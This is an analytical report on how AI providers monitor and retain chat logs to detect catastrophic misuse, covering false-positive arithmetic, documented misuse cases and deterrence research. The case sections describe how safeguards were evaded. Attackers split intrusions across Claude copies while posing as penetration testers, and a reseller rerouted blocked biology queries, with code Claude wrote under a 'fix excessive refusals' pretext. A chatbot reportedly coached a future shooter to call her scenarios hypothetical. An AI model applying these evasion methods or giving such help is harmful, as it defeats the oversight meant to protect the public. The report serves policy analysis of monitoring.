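A plotter may also learn to avoid whatever draws attention. If that cuts the chance of a flag from 1% to 0.1% per request, the chance of catching them over 300 requests falls from 95% to 26%. Warnings can help plotters adapt in this way. OpenAI's error messages and emails give honest developers a chance to fix the problem, but dishonest ones also learn from them that something has been noticed. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental alternative in which the provider slows or degrades its answers without the user knowing,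 but this could badly mislead an innocent researcher. An immediate ban gives a plotter less opportunity to learn by trial and error, provided they cannot return under another name.

A provider can estimate these probabilities by hiring biologists and specialists in breaking AI safeguards, having them attempt a few dozen dangerous requests each, and counting how many of them the monitors catch. The result would reflect grouped errors and at least some adaptation, both of which the formula leaves out.

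### Ten plotters among 100 million users

Plotters are also so rare that even an accurate monitor could flag far more innocent users than plotters. Suppose, again for illustration, that a service has 100 million users, of whom ten are planning mass murder. If its monitor flags 90% of plotters and 0.01% of innocent users, it would flag nine plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. A reviewer who opened a flagged account at random would have less than one chance in 1,000 of finding a plotter.

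That error rate is also much harder to meet than it looks, because it applies to users, not requests. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless requests and every user sent 300, it would flag about 3 million innocent people. To flag only 10,000 of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 3 million.

The research prototypes are a long way from this. Magnet wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless histories, which would amount to 3.6 million people on a service of this size. TwinGate's limit of 0.2% applies to each request, so if its errors were independent, a user who sent 300 harmless requests could have up to a 45% chance of being blocked at least once. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Such rates may be tolerable when the only consequence is a refused answer or a second automated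 check, but they rule out sending every flag to a human, let alone to the police.

Providers therefore need further stages of review. In the example, suppose a stronger model reads the full history of each flagged account and passes 90% of the plotters and 1% of the innocent users on to trained staff. The staff then read those accounts, recognise 90% of the plotters among them, and wrongly suspect 5% of the innocent users.

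| Stage (illustrative figures) | Plotters still under suspicion | Innocent users still under suspicion | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | About 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| After automated scoring | 9 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After a stronger model reads the history | 8.1 | About 100 | About 1 in 13 |
| After human review | 7.3 | About 5 | About 3 in 5 |

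The stronger model makes human review practical. At half an hour per account, staff would need 5,000 hours to read 10,000 histories but only 54 hours to read the 108 that remain, few enough for investigators to take each one seriously.

Each stage also misses some of the plotters. In the example, about three of the ten go undetected, and missing even one may be unacceptable when the attack could cause mass casualties. A provider can miss fewer by lowering its thresholds, but this puts more innocent people on the list.

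The gain depends on the stages making different mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends that safeguards in general be layered so that they fail independently. If the stronger model is suspicious of the same virologists as the classifier, it might pass on half of the 10,000 instead of 1%, and staff would have to review 5,000 histories. The stored record helps because a reviewer with only the flagged request would have to guess from the same words as the classifier. A reviewer who can read three weeks of context may see at once that a worrying question about a virus came from somebody writing a vaccine thesis.

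Monitoring a smaller group also reduces false flags. If only 100,000 approved users had access to a model's most dangerous biological abilities, an error rate of 0.01% would produce ten false flags, which staff could review in an afternoon.

### When the plot lasts longer than the record

Monitoring across requests can use only the requests a provider has kept. Suppose a careful plotter sends one relevant request a week for six months. A provider that deletes records after 30 days never holds more than about five of them at once. If the pattern is recognisable only after ten requests, no monitor could detect it from those records. A provider that kept everything would have ten by the tenth week.

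A slow plotter also gives the classifier fewer chances to flag a request. At the illustrative rate of 1% per request, 26 requests produce at least one flag 23% of the time, compared with 95% for 300 requests. So the plotter who most needs to be caught through a pattern across requests is also the one whose records are deleted first. But a plotter can't always work slowly, because someone who needs help with dying cells in a laboratory can't wait a week between questions.

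A provider can track a user's behavior over a longer period without keeping every conversation. It can keep flagged exchanges and classifier scores, as Anthropic does. It can also save each user's most suspicious prompts, as in the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, or keep a Magnet-style checklist of what the user has obtained. In the example, a running total of low suspicion scores would keep growing over all 26 weeks even if the provider deleted the text after 30 days.

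These substitutes have their own weaknesses. If a provider keeps only a score, a reviewer can't check the text behind it for evidence of guilt or an innocent explanation. If checklist entries never expire, a chemistry teacher who uses the service for years will gradually fill the list, so the provider must let old entries lapse or accept more false positives. All of the substitutes preserve only what looked at least slightly suspicious when it arrived. If a provider learns in June how a certain kind of plot begins, it can search its full log for other people doing the same thing, but if it keeps that log for only 30 days, the search reaches back only to May.

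For attacks carried out by the model itself, 30 days of records is more than enough, because an attack like those in AISI's network test typically takes less than a day. The provider would also need a monitor that raises an alarm within hours and someone on duty to respond.

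## What have the records done in real cases?

AI providers have used their records to cut off spies, hackers and weapons engineers, and reportedly to warn police in Florida about two users who described violence. Prosecutors have used chat histories as evidence in court. In the best-documented failure, OpenAI banned a user over violent conversations, decided not to tell the police, and learned eight months later that she had killed eight people. None of the main cases providers have published involves using logs to stop an attack meant to kill hundreds.

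### A spying campaign that ran on Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. It attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

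This was a decomposition attack, in which the group's software split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved each move to a more serious stage.

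This got the group past Claude's safeguards for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic has not said which signal led to the detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it was putting out as text, a sign that it was sifting through stolen files. Both clues are metadata, so an investigator could see them without reading the prompts.

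Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It has not said how long the group had been operating before September. The attacks moved much faster than the investigation. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the network behind it, with two to ten minutes of work from its human supervisor.

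Anthropic also saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Banning an account stops the use of Claude but leaves any back door in the victim's network open, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more than the bans. Interrupting espionage late still limits how much the spies can steal, but if the group had wanted to wreck a chemical plant, the intrusions that succeeded before anyone noticed might have been enough.

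### Weapons engineers, virologists and stolen keys

Anthropic published a larger set of cases in September 2026, covering the previous nine months. It chose notable or new cases and warns that they are not typical. In the case closest to a mass-casualty weapon, a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of over 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Its members hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

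The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work, banned its accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude, so the ban slowed the programme but did not end it.

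In other weapons cases, small details in a long record revealed the purpose of the work. One user in China was building software to plan the jamming of radars and air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A team in Russia that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones kept using the same coordinates in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target.

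The five biology cases are harder to judge because the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. Although the block had already denied them an answer, Anthropic investigated and discovered a platform that was reselling access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

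The platform hid its customers' requests by sending them through a zero-retention service, but its developers did their own work through resold Claude accounts outside that service. In that work, they referred openly to customers who disliked being blocked. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and soon had new subscriptions under new identities. The developers then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of that code because they described the change as a fix for excessive refusals.

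Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest ones. Anthropic could judge what help Claude had given only by reading the stored exchanges, and it concluded that the help was mostly clerical.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though a few could also have had harmful uses. This suggests that reviewers will read a lot of innocent work even when they start from a short list of suspicious institutions.

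The hacking cases show that attackers can do a lot of damage before they are banned. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, targeted more than 20 organisations, took email from at least eight of them, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Criminals associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

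The same criminals stole API keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In that time, Anthropic's records would have linked the attacks to the company that owned the key. An activist hacker who targeted European political parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, took place on Mythos or Fable, the models covered by the company's 30-day retention rule. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether that rule works. Attackers may have avoided those models because of the log, because the models have stricter safeguards, or because older models were good enough.

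### Propaganda, and a flaw found without a log

Most of OpenAI's public cases from 2026 involve propaganda. In February it described a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. In June it announced bans on two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that had written posts against American data centres and tariffs. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the posts attracted little or no visible engagement.

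A Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October had more effect. It ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI placed it at the second-highest level of a scale for influence operations, the highest rating it has given, because the operation had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. An Iranian operation disclosed the same day had run for over a year, placing nearly 100 articles under invented bylines since July 2025. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI passed information on both operations to the authorities.

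The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to write their internal reports, which named the think tank. But they also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for, even if they had not been involved, and OpenAI could not corroborate some of the activities in the reports. A log is good evidence of what a user typed, but the user may have been lying to a boss or a client, or boasting.

Google's most striking case came from outside its chat records. In May 2026 it disclosed that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a widely used system administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that Google worked with the vendor and may have stopped the attack before it began. Google's analysts concluded that an AI model had helped write the attack code, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations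 and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini. If it was another company's model, that company may have had a record of the whole conversation without knowing it was important.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers sometimes use different AI models at different stages of an operation. For example, the Chinese user who was planning to jam air defences was running a model on a private network alongside Claude.

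### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school, and about 25 people were injured. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

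O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not contact the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold at the time. Particle's *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees had debated whether to notify the police.

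When police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used another account. The company's system for catching banned users who come back had missed her. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) says she used the other account to get around the ban, but O'Leary's letter does not say when the attacker opened it.

What she wrote is less certain, because the fullest report comes from the magazine Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources. The magazine reported that OpenAI closed her account after she asked for advice about mass killing at a real shopping mall. On her other account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to leave out real locations and call her scenarios hypothetical, then described what a shotgun could do in a crowded classroom, according to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).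 In November, the magazine added that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and suggested improvements, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on either article.

If these reports are right, the account OpenAI missed held stronger evidence than the one it banned. The banned account contained talk of killing at a mall, while the chats in the other involved a classroom, a weapon and a homemade part. OpenAI had already judged the user too dangerous to keep, but nobody there connected the other account with that user.

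The threshold was also badly suited to early warning. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so a rule that requires imminence will exclude many of the warnings that give police the most time to act. O'Leary says that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account to the police today.

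No one can know whether a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and asserts that one phone call could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But the police would have needed grounds to act on months-old conversations that OpenAI's staff had found inconclusive, and any action would have had to keep her from attacking for another eight months. OpenAI has refused to show the province the conversations, so provincial officials cannot judge how clear the warning was.

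The decision also looks easier in hindsight than it was. Referring every similar conversation to the police might have sent them to ten harmless people or to a thousand, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which number is closer.

### Two warnings in Florida

Two reported cases in Florida ended differently. On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly told Claude she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Early the next morning, she allegedly mentioned getting a new gun and a "last chance". Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages, and its staff reviewed them and reported her to the police, according to an arrest report cited in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Deputies detained her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat. The sheriff said she had told investigators she used AI like a diary. Anthropic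 has not confirmed how it handled the case.

In the other case, OpenAI contacted the police about a ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) relays this from the Washington Post.

The arrest report, if accurate, shows that a flag can quickly lead to a human review and a police visit. It doesn't show that Anthropic prevented a shooting, because someone who writes a threat in what she regards as a diary may not mean to carry it out. The case was also very easy to act on, because she named a target, a weapon and an intention in plain words, and deputies could find her. A careful plotter would avoid all of this, and Van Rootselaar reportedly learned how to avoid some of it from the chatbot itself.

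### Chat histories in court

Prosecutors have used chat records in cases where AI companies' own monitoring played no part. In the best-known case, federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht in October 2025 with starting a fire that later became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to an affidavit, he had asked ChatGPT for a picture of people running from a fire. After calling the emergency services, he asked whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. Prosecutors argue that he was preparing an innocent explanation. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer argued that the logs were "neither a confession nor a crime scene" (Levenson, *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations*).

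In April 2026, days before two University of South Florida students went missing, a roommate of one of them allegedly asked ChatGPT what would happen if someone put a person in a garbage bag and threw it in a dumpster. ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and he allegedly then asked how anyone would find out. Prosecutors later charged him with both murders. Levenson mentions no warning to the police before the students disappeared, so this appears to be another record that existed before the killings but that investigators read only afterward.

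Chats have also featured in at least one case that ended in a murder conviction. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes an 18-year-old in Virginia who had asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property. He received a 25-year sentence in 2025.

Bradbury reports that The Washington Post found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. The total includes both civil and criminal cases, and the chats did not always come from the provider. One student who had damaged 17 cars asked ChatGPT whether anyone would find out, and then let police search his phone. When police get the chats from a user's phone, the provider's retention period for abuse monitoring makes no difference.

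Providers are nonetheless handing over more records. OpenAI disclosed the content of more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

In these cases, the chats mostly help to show what a known suspect intended or knew. To attribute a major attack, investigators would often have to start with a pathogen or a piece of malware and no suspect, then find the right account among millions. None of the court cases described by Levenson, Malkin or Bradbury involves such a search.

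### How much of this is terrorism?

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, keeps a tracker of incidents involving AI. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

That shows that some violent people use chatbots. It doesn't show that the AI caused the deaths linked to these incidents, since an attacker who asked a chatbot about a gun might have killed as many people without asking. The incidents also average roughly two deaths each, which is grave but far below the scale of catastrophic misuse.

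Glazzard and co-authors argue in the journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many predictions of greater danger rest on worst-case reasoning instead of demonstrated use. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple, and easy to obtain and adapt.

The tracker is consistent with this view. An attacker who uses a chatbot to plan a shooting is using a cheap, simple tool for a familiar kind of crime. If most terrorists continue this way, logs will be more useful against shootings and bombings than against engineered pandemics. The sceptics' argument is weaker as a forecast because it draws on what terrorists did with earlier technology, and a model that made a difficult weapon cheap and simple would meet the same criteria for adoption.

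### What the public cases leave out

A case usually becomes public because a provider chose to publish it, police made an arrest, or someone carried out an attack. Each route leaves out different information. Providers have an interest in publishing cases they handled well, and prosecutors cite the chats that help their case. Journalists look for warnings that a company missed, but find them only after an attack.

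The public cases include only people whom logging did not deter. Someone who considered asking a chatbot for help with a bomb, but gave up because the company might be watching, would leave no trace. The public cases would therefore look much the same whether logging deterred nobody or nine out of ten plotters.

Plots that no one detected are missing too, so it's impossible to calculate how often detection works. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. Without knowing how many accounts broke those rules, we can't tell what share it caught, which could be 92% if there were 900 or 1% if there were 83,200.

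The case reports also omit the number of innocent users whom providers banned, investigated or reported to the police. Without that number, readers cannot judge how accurate the monitors are, because the successes could be a small share of everything the monitors flagged.

Few of the cases were catastrophic in intent or scale. The hackers wanted secrets or money, and the attackers in court cases used guns and fire. The Yemeni missile cell came closest in intent, but its known test failed. The virologists worked with the most dangerous material, but there is no evidence that they wanted to release it. Catastrophic plots are so rare that providers may not have had one to catch, but they may also have missed one.

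Arrests that began without a provider's help could give a fairer measure of the detection rate. When police uncovered a plot through an informant or a suspicious purchase, the provider could check whether its systems had already flagged the suspect's accounts. If they had flagged six of 30 such suspects, the detection rate for plots of that kind would be around 20%. Of Van Rootselaar's accounts, one would count as flagged and, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, one as missed. Providers could publish such figures without naming anyone, though they would leave out plotters whom nobody caught.

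## Does the risk of being traced deter terrorists?

Fear of being traced probably deters some of the people a terrorist attack depends on, such as suppliers and wavering recruits, but it has little effect on an attacker who expects to die. Public cases do not include the plotters whom logging deterred, so the best available evidence is indirect. It comes from studies of ordinary crime and ordinary internet users, and from a long dispute among political scientists about whether states can deter terrorists at all.

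### The attacker's choice as a sum

Suppose an attacker weighs what an attack might achieve against what it might cost. Let s be the chance that the attack succeeds and V the value the attacker places on success. Let p be the chance that investigators identify the attacker, and C the cost of the punishment that follows. The attacker goes ahead if

sV − pC > 0.

Suppose s = 0.2, V = 100 and C = 50. If p is 0.1, then sV − pC is 20 − 5 = 15, and the attacker goes ahead. If logging raises p to 0.5, the result is 20 − 25 = −5, and the attacker is deterred. The result changes sign at p = 0.4, so logging that raised p only from 0.1 to 0.35 would not deter this attacker.

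For someone ready to die, C is close to zero. The sum is then 20 whatever the value of p, so even perfect tracing does not deter them. If the police interrupt half of the plots, s falls to 0.1 and the sum to 10. The attacker still tries because the sum is above zero, but only half as many attempts succeed.

Attribution after an attack therefore discourages only would-be attackers with something to lose, while interrupting an attack protects victims from the others too.

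Committed attackers may also avoid AI systems if they expect to be caught before they can act. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success alone and a 20% chance with an AI system's help, but the provider's monitoring would lead the police to 60% of the plotters who use it in time to stop them. The chance of success with AI is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so the attacker does better without it. Logging would not prevent the attempt, but it would keep the attacker from benefiting from AI unless they could find a model that nobody logs.

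Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of s and p, which may be far from the truth. A log can't deter people who don't think of it as a risk. Two of the people whose chats later featured in court cases allegedly asked ChatGPT whether anyone would find out. Both were apparently worried about getting caught, yet they put the question to a system that kept a record of it.

### Getting caught matters more than the sentence

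Doubling p has the same effect as doubling C in the formula, but real offenders do not respond equally to the two. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological research, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) also ranks likelihood first and severity last, with the speed of punishment in between.

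Some evidence on severity comes from cases where the penalty rises suddenly. In Florida, offenders face adult courts from the age of 18, but a study of individual crime histories found no clear drop in offending at that birthday. In a national survey, young men who had reached the adult age in their state rated their chance of being jailed for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but there were no convincing signs that they committed less crime. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law had more effect, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence than among similar people who did not.

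Police presence has a more consistent effect on crime. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. During terrorism alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, the number of police around the National Mall rose by perhaps half, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, police doubled their patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

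Nagin distinguishes between police as "sentinels", whose presence discourages people from committing a crime, and police as "apprehension agents", who catch offenders afterwards. He regards the sentinel role as the main source of deterrence. There is little strong evidence that catching offenders deters others, as opposed to keeping the offenders themselves off the streets. This weakens the case for relying on a log as a deterrent if investigators open it only after an attack, since such a log mainly helps them catch offenders. A provider that visibly blocks requests and closes accounts is closer to a sentinel.

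Surveillance cameras are a closer comparison, because they also produce a record that someone may or may not look at. Piza and colleagues (*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, 2019) pooled 76 evaluations that compared places with and without cameras, before and after installation. Crime fell by 13% where there were cameras, according to the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (*CCTV Toolkit technical report*, 2023) convert the same result to 10%. By the College's figures, drug crime fell by 20% and vehicle and property crime by 14%. Violent crime fell by about 4% in the 29 evaluations that covered it, which could be due to chance.

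Crime fell by roughly 15% where operators monitored security cameras live. Where the cameras only recorded, it fell by about 2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Live monitoring was not assigned at random, so the monitored places may have differed in other ways. Cameras also did best alongside several other measures, such as better lighting or security guards, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to the cameras alone.

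Even live monitoring is of limited use if the operators can't summon help quickly. Gaffney and colleagues describe English control rooms whose staff watched crimes happen but had no direct line to the police, so they had to dial the emergency number and their calls got no priority. An AI provider would be in much the same position if its reviewers found a plot on a Saturday night and had no agreed contact in the police.

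Studies of this kind could not cover catastrophic attacks because mass-casualty plots are far too rare. Piza and colleagues accepted an evaluation only if the areas with and without cameras had each recorded at least 20 crimes. Cameras had no clear effect on violent crime, the nearest category. But many assaults are impulsive, and someone who plans an attack for months has much more time to think about getting caught.

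### What people stopped reading after Snowden

Other research looks at what people do when they learn that someone may be watching them online. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting phone records and, through a programme called PRISM, data from large internet companies. The surveillance was already under way, so researchers could study the effect of people finding out about it.

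*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views over 32 months. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures, and measured the gap between the lines at the time of the disclosures. Views dropped immediately by about 30%. The drop was just under 25% when Penney excluded the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers because of two wars in Gaza.

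Views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by about 15% at the same time, so part of the drop was unrelated to terrorism. Penney attributes the remaining 10 percentage points to fear of surveillance. Views of the sensitive articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month, but then began shrinking by about 26,000 a month.

The later decline is weaker evidence than the sudden drop. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, praises Penney's method but points out that the page-view counts cover only desktop computers. Readers were moving to phones in those years, which could account for some of the decline.

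Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. They had people rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get someone into trouble, then tracked searches for those terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. US searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%, according to Tucker's note *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, published by Wittes (2014). In the other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". Marthews and Tucker could not tell from the data whether users had moved to another search engine.

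Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that most people soon lost interest. US use of Tor, which hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10%, but only from the third to the fifth week after the first reports. Searches for "privacy" barely changed, and the birth of a British prince that summer drew far more searches. Preibusch measured whether people tried to protect themselves, whereas Penney measured whether they avoided risky subjects. Both findings could be right, because skipping an article takes less effort than installing new software.

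These studies show that awareness of surveillance can change what people read, even when the reading is legal and the risk of punishment is tiny. They offer little evidence about terrorists. Nearly all the readers who stayed away from the article on dirty bombs must have been innocent and curious. They gave up almost nothing by staying away, so their V in the formula was close to zero and a faint worry was enough to deter them. A committed attacker's V is very large, so a 10% drop among curious readers doesn't show that any attackers were deterred.

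The drop is also a drawback of logging. If people avoid asking an AI system about anthrax, some of them will be students, journalists and worried parents with good reasons to ask.

### Can states deter terrorists at all?

Many security specialists have doubted that terrorists can be deterred. Robert Pape, who studied suicide attacks, described many terrorists as "willing to die, and so not deterred by fear of punishment". The political scientist Richard Betts pointed out that terrorists often have no "return address" at which a state could retaliate. A RAND study called deterrence too limiting and too naïve a concept for the fight against terrorism. Suicide attacks also rose from 41 in the 1980s to 100 in the 1990s and 174 in the four years from 2000 to 2003.

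Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) set out and answer these objections in *Deterring Terrorism*. They argue that terrorist groups are rational enough to deter because the groups choose tactics that serve their goals and drop those that do not. For example, groups took up suicide attacks because these had worked against democracies. Deterrence can work on an adversary that is not perfectly rational, as long as its decisions depend enough on what it stands to gain or lose.

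Terrorists who do not fear for their lives may still fear harm to their cause. Most terrorist groups care mainly about a local conflict, and an outside power can often help turn that conflict against them. For example, the Philippine and US governments accommodated some of the political goals of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the southern Philippines, and made clear that it would lose these gains if it worked with al-Qaida. For a group like this, C is the loss of its political gains, and it can be large even if every member is willing to die.

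A group may also have territory to lose. Al-Qaida had bases in Afghanistan until 2001. The Abu Sayyaf Group operated from two Philippine islands, where government forces found and killed many of its members with American help. If a group is too scattered to find, a state can still cut off its funds, restrict its members' travel or arm its enemies.

Trager and Zagorcheva also cite a 1996 agreement in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. They judged that the agreement had generally limited the conflict. That restraint ended when Israel and Hezbollah went to war in the summer of 2006, within months of the article's publication.

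These threats work only if the state knows which group to blame. A log could help investigators link an attempted attack to a particular organisation, and the state could then direct its response at that organisation's territory or political gains. A chat record that leads to one anonymous account holder, with no link to a group, is not enough for this.

The critics' case is stronger for lone attackers, who have no territory, allies or negotiations to protect and may not plan to survive. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed herself, so the threat of later punishment could not have mattered much. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that some organisations also cannot be deterred, because they are highly motivated and want what the state most wants to prevent. They place few groups in this category, mainly parts of al-Qaida. But a group that wants to kill as many people as possible is especially likely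 to belong there, so the category matters more for catastrophic misuse than its size suggests.

If such a group fears retaliation, it may also hold back from small attacks while it prepares a larger one. A state or an AI provider that saw fewer signs of plotting might then wrongly conclude that deterrence was working.

Identification is a reward for groups that want credit for an attack. Suppose it is worth 10 points to the group, so that C is −10. With s = 0.2 and V = 100, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the sum from 21 to 25, so better attribution makes the attack slightly more attractive. But even a group that plans to claim an attack needs secrecy until it has happened. The group also wants to publicise its name and cause while hiding where its bomb-maker and banker live. Tracing can therefore still hurt the people behind such a group.

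### People with more to lose

A large attack usually needs more people than those who carry it out. Trager and Zagorcheva describe a terrorist organisation as a system of leaders, financiers, logisticians, foot soldiers and sympathisers, some much less committed than others. The less committed sometimes include financiers, who may have businesses and families and do not expect to die for the cause.

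Suppose a supplier of laboratory equipment values the attack's success at 20 instead of 100, but would suffer just as much from prison. With s = 0.2 and C = 50, the supplier backs out once p exceeds 0.08, whereas the committed attacker who also feared prison backed out only once p exceeded 0.4. So a log with only a modest chance of exposing anyone might still deter the supplier.

For people like this, C may be much larger than the sentence. Nagin notes that people can lose their job, their social standing and their family's respect just by being arrested, and that these losses may far exceed the legal penalty. A university chemist or a licensed dealer in hazardous materials could lose a career before a trial begins. Attribution after an attack might also deter people like this. If financiers know that investigators will spend years tracing everyone behind a mass killing, some may refuse to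 pay for one.

Trager and Zagorcheva recommend threatening punishment in the early stages of a plot, when the plotters are least sure of success. Some people who would die in an attack that was certain to work may be unwilling to start on one that could fail. Preparations for the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, began as early as 1996, and over the next five years the plotters arranged money, visas and flying lessons.

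By this formula, a plotter is easier to deter early on. If a plotter who is just starting out puts the chance of success at 0.05, with V = 100 and C = 50, a p of just over 0.1 is enough to deter. Many questions to a chatbot would come at this stage, while the plotter is still finding out what is possible. But being caught early tends to bring lighter penalties. If the only penalty is a closed account, with a C of 2, the result is still 3 even when detection is certain, so the plotter is not deterred. Early detection through logs deters far more if it can lead to a police investigation.

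States and providers can achieve only so much by frightening helpers. A supplier who doesn't know what an order is for has no reason to worry about being traced. A group can often replace people who drop out, though virologists and weapons engineers are harder to replace than drivers. AI may also reduce the need for helpers, because a plotter who can get technical advice from a model no longer has to recruit an expert who might refuse or go to the police. Monitoring that advice restores some of the risk the plotter would have run by asking a person.

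### Logs that plotters know about, and logs they don't

The readers in Penney's study changed their behaviour only after newspapers exposed the NSA's surveillance, which had begun earlier. But monitoring can detect a plotter who has never heard of it, and may do so more easily, because people who feel unobserved are less careful about what they type.

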